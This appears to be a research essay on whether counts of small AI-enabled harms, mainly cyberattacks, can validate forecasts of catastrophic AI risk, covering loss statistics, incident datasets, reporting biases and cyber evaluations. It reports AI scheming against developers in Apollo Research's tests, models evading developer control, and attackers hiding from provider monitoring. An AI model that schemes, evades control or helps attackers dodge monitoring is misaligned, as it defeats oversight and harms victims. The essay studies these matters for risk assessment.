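Something similar could happen with AI safeguards. Suppose a developer adds filters that stop its model from writing scam messages. Reported fraud falls, and the developer takes this as a reason to release a stronger model. If the people capable of causing a catastrophe use stolen copies of the stronger model without the filters, the risk of catastrophe has grown even though the surrogate, reported fraud, has improved.

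Supporters can point out that CAST discredited a treatment but not the forecast that patients with extra beats were at high risk. A doctor who used extra beats only to identify those patients was right to do so, and the proposal for AI is likewise to test forecasts. This answer works as long as nobody acts on the forecasts, but developers use risk indicators to choose safeguards, and every new safeguard may change how small harms relate to large ones.

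Supporters can also say that CAST is famous because it went wrong, while blood pressure has held up well as a surrogate for strokes across many drugs. That seems fair, but doctors know which surrogates held up because they could count strokes and deaths. In CAST, 89 deaths were enough to reverse accepted practice. Nobody could run the equivalent trial for AI catastrophes.

AI research offers a milder example of an indicator that predicted less than hoped. In May 2024, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research built early-warning tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In December it released tests that measure scheming more directly. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares 22 models' results on both sets, with 100 runs of each test per model. The early tests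 had low to medium power to predict results on the later ones, depending on the analysis. The easy versions of the early tests were somewhat useful, while the hard versions were uninformative or misleading.

Apollo Research also looked for pass marks that would give warning, so that no model fell below the mark on the early tests but reached the mark on the later ones. Some pairs of marks missed few models, but often only because almost no model could reach the later mark. Scores on the early tests correlated strongly with general ability (0.82). Scores on the later tests correlated with it much less (0.41, not statistically significant), probably because they also depended on what a model tended to do.

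This was a small and informal analysis, and Apollo Research partly blames the design of its own hard tests, on which many models scored zero. It also compares tests with tests, so it is not direct evidence about either link. Sheahan and Carroll's comparison of mild with staged high-stakes misbehaviour points the other way. The Apollo result is still worrying because the conditions were so favourable. One organisation designed both sets of tests, only months apart, and ran them on the same models. Fraud and catastrophe are much further apart than those two sets of tests. However, Apollo Research discovered the weakness by checking its early tests against something else, which is the practice that supporters want to spread.

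### Estimating rare losses from common ones

Insurers regularly estimate the frequency of losses larger than any they have seen. They fit a curve to the sizes of past losses and extend it. If this worked for cyber losses, small harms would help us estimate the risk of catastrophe even if we didn't fully understand the causes.

Cyber losses have a heavy tail, meaning very large losses are much more common than they would be under an exponential distribution. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts the median reported loss for 2015 to 2024 at $603,000 and the mean at $14 million, about 23 times as much.

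The usual model for such a tail is the Pareto distribution, or power law. The probability that a loss *X* exceeds an amount *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*x* / *x*_min)^(−*a*)

where *x*_min is the smallest loss that the curve covers and *a*, the tail index, sets how quickly large losses thin out. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. Suppose there are 1,000 losses a year above $100,000. A loss of $1 billion is 10,000 times *x*_min, so the expected yearly number above $1 billion is 1,000 × 10,000^(−*a*).

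| Tail index *a* | Expected losses above $1 billion per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 | about 8 months |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

All three rows start from the same number of losses above $100,000, so even a careful count of those losses would not show which row applies.

Larger losses do more total damage than smaller ones if *a* is below 1, and less if it is above 1. If *a* is 0.7, losses ten times as large are about five times as rare, so they do twice as much damage in total. If *a* is 1.5, they are about 32 times as rare and do a third as much. At 1 or below, the mean is also infinite, and the average of the observed losses never converges, however many there are. Real losses can't be infinite, because the amount of money in the world is finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) still defends such models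 because they often fit the data better, and warns that capping them can give varying or misleading results.

Published estimates of *a* for cyber losses vary considerably. Chen and Wang's review cites two earlier studies that put it between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents. Eling and colleagues estimated values around 0.8 from the Advisen database and slightly above 1 from a database by the software company SAS, which includes only losses above $100,000. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) also used Advisen in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*. They could use only 3,792 of more than 132,000 events, because the others lacked a loss figure or basic facts about the company. Most of their estimates were below 0.5. The last column of the next table applies each estimate to the example of 1,000 losses a year.

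| Estimate | Data | Tail index *a* | Losses above $1 billion per year in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malavasi and colleagues | Advisen | mostly below 0.5 | more than 10 |
| Studies cited by Chen and Wang | Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.6 to 4 |
| Eling and colleagues | Advisen | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Eling and colleagues | SAS | 1.06 to 1.25 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

All the estimates imply a heavy tail, and in most of them *a* is below 1. But the implied frequencies, which are what matter here, range from one in a hundred years to more than ten a year. Two of the rows use the same database. Part of the difference probably comes from how the studies decided where the tail begins. Eling and colleagues chose the cut-off with a statistical criterion, while Malavasi and colleagues summarised the results over many cut-offs.

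*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) is sometimes cited alongside these figures for its estimate of 0.7 ± 0.1, but that estimate is based on the number of personal identities lost per event, so it does not directly measure financial losses.

The largest known losses allow a rough check on *a*. Of the 103 extreme events from 2015 to 2019, about 27 cost more than $100 million and five cost $1 billion or more. That drop over a tenfold increase in size implies an *a* of about 0.7. But with only five events at the top, the data are compatible with any value between about 0.4 and 1.2, a range that covers nearly the whole table.

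Small losses contribute almost nothing to any of these figures. Eling and colleagues based their estimates on the largest 211 or 616 of the 5,714 Advisen losses, depending on the cut-off. Statisticians discard the rest because a power law usually describes only the tail. The example above applies one curve down to $100,000, so it gives extrapolation from small losses more credit than the method allows.

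The result also depends on the choice of curve, because curves that give similar rates for the largest losses on record can give very different rates for larger ones. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the losses are distributed in a bell shape, also has a heavy tail. Fitting it to the Cyentia Institute's median of $603,000 and 95th percentile of $32 million gives 1.4 losses a year of $1 billion or more in the example, almost the same as a power law with an *a* of 0.7. But the power law implies a loss above $100 billion every 16 years, while the lognormal curve implies one every 2,400 years, a 150-fold difference.

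Even a perfect fit would not establish the severity ladder assumption, because small and large losses can lie on one smooth curve even when different people cause them in different ways. Ramjee and Leverett describe earlier research that attributed the power law in ransom payments to a mixture of several groups, each with its own distribution.

The two-step attack has a counterpart here. If AI doubles the number of losses without changing *a*, billion-dollar losses also double, as supporters would expect. But if AI lowers *a* from 1.0 to 0.9 and the number of losses above $100,000 stays the same, billion-dollar losses become two and a half times as frequent. That increase can't be detected from the yearly count of losses above $100,000.

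Researchers might detect such a change from the *sizes* of losses, which is probably the best reply to the whole argument. The standard error of *a* is roughly *a* divided by the square root of the number of losses in the tail. With 1,000 tail losses before the change and 1,000 after it, a fall in *a* from 1.0 to 0.9 would be a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so researchers would have a fair chance of noticing it. With 200 in each period, the fall would be about as large as the standard error, and they would probably miss it. Eling and colleagues had between 97 and 616 tail losses in each database of monetary losses, over about twenty years.

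Typical and extreme losses have diverged in the past. The Cyentia Institute tracked both from 2008 to 2024, adjusting for inflation.

| Type of incident | Median loss, 2008 | Median loss, 2024 | 90th percentile, 2008 | 90th percentile, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $155,500 | $3.2 million | $5.0 million | $27.6 million |
| System intrusion | $645,000 | $1.3 million | $221.3 million | $7.4 million |

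The 90th percentile is still far from a catastrophe in most of these cases. The early figures for intrusions may also be too high, because mainly the big cases became public in those years. Someone tracking only the typical ransomware loss would have correctly concluded that extreme losses were growing, although extreme losses grew much less than the typical loss. For intrusions, the typical loss doubled while the loss at the 90th percentile fell by 97 percent.

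## How well AI-assisted attacks can be counted and attributed

The arguments on both sides so far assume that researchers can count AI-assisted attacks. The invented validation study could show that the indicator beat the trend because the number of intrusions was known to be exactly 38. If real counts are badly wrong, a test of the link between an indicator and small harms can pass a useless indicator or fail a good one. Existing records are a weak guide to how many attacks took place and an even weaker guide to how much difference AI made.

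### A public list of reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public dataset by the security writer Daniel Miessler, who collects published reports of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. On 17 November 2026 it contained 289 attacks.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks that AI ran at least partly by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
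| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200. Miessler grades each entry by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI.

| Grade | Evidence required | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, with evidence such as usage logs, recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model | 146 |
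| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code comments that a language model seems to have written | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim | 33 |

An attack can count as "confirmed" on an AI company's statement about its own users, without a check by a second party, and outsiders can't inspect the company's logs. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers.

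The grades also concern only whether attackers used AI, not what they gained from it. Russian state hackers built calls to a language model into LameHug, malware that collected documents in Ukraine. Such calls are among the best evidence of AI use. But Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication over traditional malware. LameHug therefore clearly belongs in a count of AI-assisted attacks, but it should add almost nothing to an estimate of the additional harm from AI.

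The mix of attacks has also changed. All five entries for 2023 concern faked voices or faces, as do at least ten of the 27 for 2024, and four of those ten were only attempts. Someone testing a score for breaking into computer networks would have to remove most of these entries, leaving almost no data from before 2025.

The entries are also not independent of one another. Eight of the 27 attacks in 2024 come from two OpenAI disclosures, in February and October, about hacking groups using ChatGPT. If OpenAI had not disclosed them, the total for the year would have been about 30 percent lower. Each entry is also one operation, however many victims it had, so a criminal who extorts 17 organisations adds the same amount to the count as one who tries to fool one executive and fails.

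According to the site, its numbers show "what got noticed and written up", and Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, expects that the list has missed some attacks and got others wrong. The list is a useful index of public reports, but anyone who uses it as an outcome series has to show separately that reports track attacks.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

AI companies can see something that other investigators rarely see, which is what the attacker asked the model to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' methods that SaferAI also used for its risk models. Then they gave each account a risk score from 0 to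 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the attacker's intent is, how skilled they are and how they avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from their prompts and use of tools.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model is able to help with the harm requested, and whether the attacker reached it through an interface that allows automation.
- Impact, up to 30 points, covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's safety classifiers (programs that flag dangerous activity) and its investigators.

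The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Many accounts may lie close to the cut-off, so a modest increase in scores could have moved them over it. If the scores follow a bell curve, an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations in the average would produce the whole change. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

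Guru and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the score. In the second six months, attackers asked for less help with writing malware and phishing messages, and more help with tasks they would normally do once inside a network, such as listing its user accounts. The changes were modest, between 6 and 12 percent for the reported techniques.

Security analysts often judge attackers by their skill and by the number of techniques they use, but neither predicted the risk score well. The correlation with skill was 0.28, after Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid correlating it with itself. The correlation with the number of techniques was 0.27. Each therefore accounts for 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers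 each used about as many.

One plausible explanation for the weak correlations is that AI now makes up for missing skill, so unskilled attackers can be dangerous. But the sample alone could also produce them. It leaves out skilled attackers who hid their purpose from Anthropic or ran a model on their own computers, as well as accounts whose activity was too unclear to classify. The correlation among the remaining attackers may be well below the correlation among all attackers.

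A more basic problem with using the score to validate an indicator is that Anthropic supplies the model, decides which accounts to investigate, and has its own model and staff grade them. In a good medical trial, by contrast, the people who judge whether a patient has improved don't know which treatment the patient received. Anthropic's multiple roles can distort the score even if everyone acts in good faith. For example, if its classifiers become more sensitive, the average Impact score may rise even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

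The Vulnerability part is worse for this purpose because it partly measures the same thing as a capability evaluation. If Anthropic releases a model that is better at hacking, its capacity to help with a harmful request rises, and the risk score can rise with it whether or not anyone suffers more damage. Suppose that a third of the variation in the risk score comes from model capability and the rest is unrelated to it. The correlation between capability tests and the risk score would then be

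√(1/3) ≈ 0.58

This would follow entirely from how Anthropic built the score, though an evaluator could mistake it for respectable predictive validity. A usable outcome series would leave out the Vulnerability points and count only harm that took place, and its graders would not know which model the attacker had used. Anthropic could probably produce one from its existing records.

### Tracing two industry figures

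Security companies publish much larger numbers. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" increased 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. The headline of CrowdStrike's press release changes this to a surge in "AI-enabled attacks", and Palmer's article opens with the claim that such attacks nearly doubled.

CrowdStrike counted all attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not the group used AI in the attack. One of the groups, Renaissance Spider, used AI to translate the text of its lures. If a group like this translates only a few of its lures with AI, all its attacks still count. Another, Famous Chollima, places North Korean operatives in jobs at foreign companies under false identities. It uses AI to help invent the identities and keep the jobs, and its activity more than doubled in 2025. AI may well be one reason for the increase, but recruiting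 more people could have produced the same figure.

The figure can also rise because CrowdStrike counts more groups as AI-enabled. If it knows of ten such groups one year and 19 the next, and each carries out ten attacks a year, attacks by AI-enabled groups rise by 90 percent even though no group has become more active. CrowdStrike reports that most groups that took up AI increased their attacks, so the larger number of groups can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't separate the two effects in its announcements.

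Counting attacks by group works only if investigators can tell which group was responsible. That is getting harder, according to *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of more than 800 incidents that the security firm S-RM handled in 2025. S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups that year, up from 58 in 2024.

In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The article's opening sentence is more precise and refers to 84 percent of surveyed victims. The number comes from the security company Semperis, whose *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) states that 84 percent of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, *Ransomware pressure now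 reaches employees’ homes and families*, 2026).

The share of victims who faced an AI-assisted attack can differ from the share of attacks that used AI, because 69 percent of the organisations suffered several attacks within a year. If criminals attack a single company five times and use AI once, 100 percent of the victims faced an AI-assisted attack, but only 20 percent of the attacks used AI.

Semperis also gives two narrower figures. Forty percent of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and 44 percent said that attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. These add up to the 84 percent total, but Semperis does not explain how it calculated that total, and a simple sum would be right only if no victim reported both. The 44 percent figure doesn't belong in a test of capability evaluations. A criminal who tricks a company's badly secured AI assistant into revealing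 a password has exploited a weakness in the victim's software and may not have used AI at all.

In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65 percent of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026), AI did this through more convincing phishing emails, impersonation and theft of login details. This is closer to measuring uplift, but the survey has no comparison group. Victims had to guess how the same attack would have gone without AI, and many of them probably couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had written the email.

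The surveys are also hard to reconcile. Attacks that AI made more effective should be a subset of attacks that used AI, so their share should be smaller. But Proofpoint's figure for the first is 65 percent, well above Semperis' 40 percent for the second. The samples differ, and respondents may have understood "AI-based" to mean something much stronger than a well-written email. A researcher's choice of which number to use as the outcome could greatly change the test.

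### Why a count can rise faster than the attacks

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely people use AI, and how often its use leads to harm. Most readers take a rising count to mean only that AI use is leading to harm more often.

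An invented example shows how much reporting alone can affect the count of AI-assisted attacks. Attackers carry out 1,000 such attacks in one year and 1,500 in a later year. An attack is counted only if it passes three stages.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance that the victim notices the attack | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that someone then recognises the use of AI | 10% | 20% |
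| Chance that someone then publishes it | 40% | 50% |
| Share reported (the three chances multiplied) | 2% | 6% |
| Reported attacks | 20 | 90 |

The attacks rise by half, but the count rises to four and a half times its earlier level because changes at each stage together triple the share reported. None of these changes is implausible on its own. The same arithmetic applies to Miessler's figures, which rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025. Nobody knows what share of attacks was reported in either year. If the share doubled, true attacks rose by about half, and if it tripled, they did not rise at all.

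This error is worse than ordinary noise for a validation study because it tends to grow with the indicator. When a company announces a model that is unusually good at hacking, investigators look harder for AI in the next attack, and journalists are more willing to write about it. In the earlier example, a count of 38 intrusions favoured the indicator's forecast of 40 over the trend forecast of 25 by about 17 to 1. But if the share of intrusions that became known had risen by half in the meantime, the count without that rise would have been about 25, in line with the trend forecast.

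Companies also deliberately improve their detection. Anthropic has used the results of its study to update the classifiers that look for high-risk users. This is responsible, but it means that next year's accounts will be selected differently from this year's.

Other biases lower the count. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay that assesses six sources of evidence on AI use by attackers, cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15 percent of cybercrime to law enforcement. Many companies also don't investigate an attack deeply enough to tell whether the attacker used AI. Investigators can look for traces such as inhuman speed or malware that contacts a language model. Occasionally they find more direct evidence, as when the firm Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions the attacker had written for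 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The clearest evidence comes from the logs of companies that run models for their customers, but attackers can avoid appearing in these logs or make their activity there look harmless. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider sees the prompts. An attacker can also split the work between several providers, so that each sees only a harmless-looking part. According to the essay, attackers are likely to stop using monitored models if open-weight ones become roughly as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if ordinary attacks don't need the best models. The second condition could make this data less useful, because the better a company's safeguards work, the less it may learn about the attackers who remain.

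Suppose the number of attacks in the invented example doubles to 3,000 in a third year, but many attackers have moved to their own machines and the share reported falls back to 2 percent. The number of reported attacks drops from 90 to 60. A researcher would conclude that AI-assisted attacks had fallen by a third, and might reject an indicator that had correctly predicted the increase.

Even a complete count of AI-assisted attacks would need to be compared with the total number of attacks. If AI-assisted attacks in a country rose from 100 to 900 a year over two years, but the total stayed at 1,000 a year and the attacks did the same damage, attackers would only have changed their tools. As use of AI spreads, more attacks will involve it in some small way, and the number of AI-assisted attacks will become a weaker measure of uplift. A validation study should therefore track all attacks of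 a given type and test whether they became more frequent or more damaging as AI improved.

Results also depend heavily on whether database entries or instances of harm are counted. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. But some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases at once, so the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, up at least 5,000-fold from two in 2024.

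### What incident-reporting laws collect

Mandatory reporting could remove some of these biases, since companies would no longer choose what to disclose. The existing duties are narrow, however. Mengesha and colleagues list those in force or on the way as of May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
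| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California |

They found no other jurisdiction that required reports specific to AI or encouraged voluntary ones.

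The two American laws would yield almost no data for testing the link between indicators and small harms, because almost none of the attacks researchers would want to count are close to catastrophic in scale. The laws also cover some precursors, such as a model evading its developer's control. Reports of these could become valuable evidence about the link between small harms and catastrophe, but there will be few, and neither law requires them to be public.

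The EU's reporting duties apply to more companies, but the reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues also complain that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. The duties fall on those who provide or deploy the AI. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own server will not file a report, and its victims, who know most about the damage, have no duty to file one under these articles.

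Reports from victims would be more useful. If companies that report an ordinary break-in also had to state whether investigators had looked for signs of AI, and what they had found, researchers would know how many break-ins had been checked as well as how many showed signs of AI. Companies would need to report whether investigators had looked because "no sign of AI" means very little if nobody did.

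### What biased counts can still show

Supporters of the proposal need to know whether attacks rise when the indicator rises, or whether one kind of attack rises more than another. A biased count is enough for this if the bias stays the same, so they don't need the true number of attacks. Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same idea when they compare trends instead of absolute numbers.

To see how far this goes, write *N* for the true number of attacks of some kind and *r* for the share reported. The ratio of two counts is then

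(*N*₁ × *r*₁) / (*N*₂ × *r*₂)

If *r*₁ equals *r*₂, the reporting shares cancel, and the ratio of the counts equals the ratio of actual attacks. Ranking two kinds of attack doesn't require equal shares. If one technique has three times the count of another, the first is more common as long as its reporting share is less than three times the other's.

In Anthropic's data, 560 of the 832 attackers asked for help with developing malware, and only 54 for help with lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others in the same network). The ranking would be wrong only if Anthropic's selection had favoured malware developers by a factor of more than ten. That seems unlikely, so far more of Claude's malicious users probably wanted help with malware than with lateral movement. A validation study could use rankings like this to check whether attackers use models most for the tasks on which the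 models score best.

The same reasoning applies to the growing share of attacks that AI ran at least partly by itself. Miessler's dataset contains 13 such attacks in 2025, against 67 in which AI only assisted a human. In 2026 the figures are 79 and 98. If the true proportions had stayed the same, autonomous attacks would have to have become about four times as likely to enter the dataset, relative to assisted ones. Autonomous attacks make better news stories, so some of the change must be due to reporting. But a fourfold change within a year is a lot for reporting alone to explain, so this shift is better evidence of a real change than the growth in the total.

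The argument is much weaker for ranking models. *AI Hacking Incidents* names the model in 119 of its 289 attacks, and whether a model can be identified depends largely on whether its provider monitors users and publishes what it finds. If a company never investigates, its model will seem harmless. Ranking models by reported attacks would therefore reflect how much their providers investigate and disclose, perhaps more than how dangerous the models are. Open-weight models, which may worry people most, would appear in the ranking mainly when an attacker was careless.

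Comparisons over time lie somewhere in between. Mengesha and colleagues describe the uncertainty of each yearly estimate with a factor *u*, such that the true value lies, with 95 percent probability, between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. If the errors in two years are independent, the corresponding factor for the growth between them is

*u*^√2

This is about 2.7 if *u* is 2 and about 4.7 if *u* is 3. A threefold rise in the estimates would therefore be detectable if each estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2, but not if each is accurate only to within a factor of 3. If the same people miss the same attacks every year, the estimates share those errors, which cancel when the years are compared, so much smaller changes are detectable. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when its plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

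Researchers could check whether the bias is stable without finding every attack. Each year, an incident-response firm could search a random sample of its cases for signs of AI, applying the same written rules and equal effort to every case. With 400 cases, a finding that 30 percent show such signs would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If the share in the sample doubled while the published count grew sixfold, researchers would know roughly how much of the growth came from reporting. The search would miss attackers who used AI only for planning or for writing an email, so the 30 percent would be a minimum. The sample would also cover only companies that can afford such a firm, but that limitation would change slowly from year to year.

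## Whether cyber capability evaluations have tracked real attacks

Cyberattacks offer the best chance to test whether indicators track small harms, because evaluators publish hacking scores for many leading models and investigators regularly report on attacks. Evaluators have mostly published scores and general judgements rather than numerical forecasts of attacks, so comparing their results with later events takes some interpretation. Evaluations since early 2025 seem to have been a reasonable guide to how AI would help attackers, but a poor guide to when attacks would increase.

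### What evaluators expected in early 2025

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and other threat data, to select seven common types of attack, from phishing to attacks through previously unknown software flaws. They then looked for bottlenecks, the steps that require the most time, money or skill from attackers, and chose 50 hacking challenges that test the skills needed for those steps.

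Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 percent on avoiding detection, 30 percent on developing malware, 11 percent on gathering information and 6 percent on exploiting software flaws. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities", and that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

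The recorded attempts made the test more realistic but did not validate it, because Rodriguez and colleagues used them to choose the challenges and did not check the scores against later attacks. They argue that AI matters mainly because it lowers the cost of expensive steps in an attack, which may eventually raise the number of attacks. They compare tracking these costs to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of groceries. Other researchers could check the prediction by comparing such a cost index with attack counts, a more direct test than scores on hacking puzzles would allow.

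At about the same time, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a capability score alone cannot measure risk, which also depends on whether attackers adopt the capability and how much damage they do with it. They wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might put to a chatbot. Three leading models answered at least 90 percent of them rather than refusing, and their accuracy ranged from 33 to 55 percent. They rated the risk as moderate because this kind of help neither cut costs dramatically nor enabled complete novices to carry out an attack.

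Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example was phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although language models could write fluent phishing emails and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts phishing attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the end of a programme that gave away free domain names. The numbers then stayed roughly stable. Phishers apparently lost more from the end of free domain names than they gained from better writing, so the quality of their writing was probably not what had limited them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the new tools.

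Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the main objection to their view, which is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which capabilities will become dangerous, so testers should measure many of them and treat the results as an early warning. They partly accept this, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. They also said they would worry more if software that automates the work attackers do after breaking in became freely available, and that conditional forecast has held up rather well.

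### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, calls the first large-scale one carried out almost entirely by AI. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 still completed less than a third of AISI's simulated attack on a company network when its token budget was limited. AI could therefore already run most of an attack while models were still getting such scores.

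One likely reason is that AISI tests whether a model can finish an attack alone, while real attackers can help when it gets stuck. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model completes each with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. The chance that it completes all of them unaided is

0.9³² ≈ 3 percent

If a human can fix up to five failed steps, the chance of success rises to about 91 percent. A model can therefore be useful to a skilled spy well before it passes a test of full autonomy. Attackers can also try many organisations and continue with the easiest ones, while a tester has to use the same network every time.

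The campaign shows that a low score for autonomous hacking was a poor reason for reassurance, at least about attackers who were already skilled. One campaign is too little evidence to estimate how common such attacks were.

### Faster progress in 2026

AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human expert time, for the model to complete it with a given reliability. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80 percent chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months for these horizons in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used a similar method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's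 *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which gives the last column below.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
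| AISI's calculation from data by METR, a research non-profit | Software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AISI's February estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI's tests include only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. So AISI can tell that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, but not how far above.

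The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, so the index provides much less information about finding new flaws.

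A week earlier, the head of an industry body had told the US Congress that there was no jump. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) points to researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would reach 87 percent about a year later. Leading models then scored around 80 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 93, which Meserole calls only slightly above the projection. But gains look small when scores are close to the 100 percent limit, and a model that scores 93 percent fails about half as many tasks as one that scores 87. The test also doesn't measure hacking, so Epoch AI's index seems to be better evidence of whether there was a jump, despite its wide interval.

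If hacking ability jumped in April 2026, the indicator would be easier to test, because attacks should also depart from their trend at some point afterwards. If ability rose smoothly, researchers would have to distinguish its effect from the effects of everything else that rose smoothly.

### More patches first, then more attacks

The most visible change after April 2026 was in defence. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May.

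These are recorded flaws, not attacks, so they are not the kind of intermediate outcome needed to test a warning of harm. They could still show that the skill measured in tests carries over to real software, as attackers would also need it to. But spending rose at the same time. Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The count for May was 3.6 times the baseline. If the organisations spent three times as much on the search and found as many flaws per dollar as before, the count would have tripled without better AI, which would then account for a gain of only about 20 percent.

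Some direct evidence suggests that older tools were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly checked its code with several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is a hard test, though, because its code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

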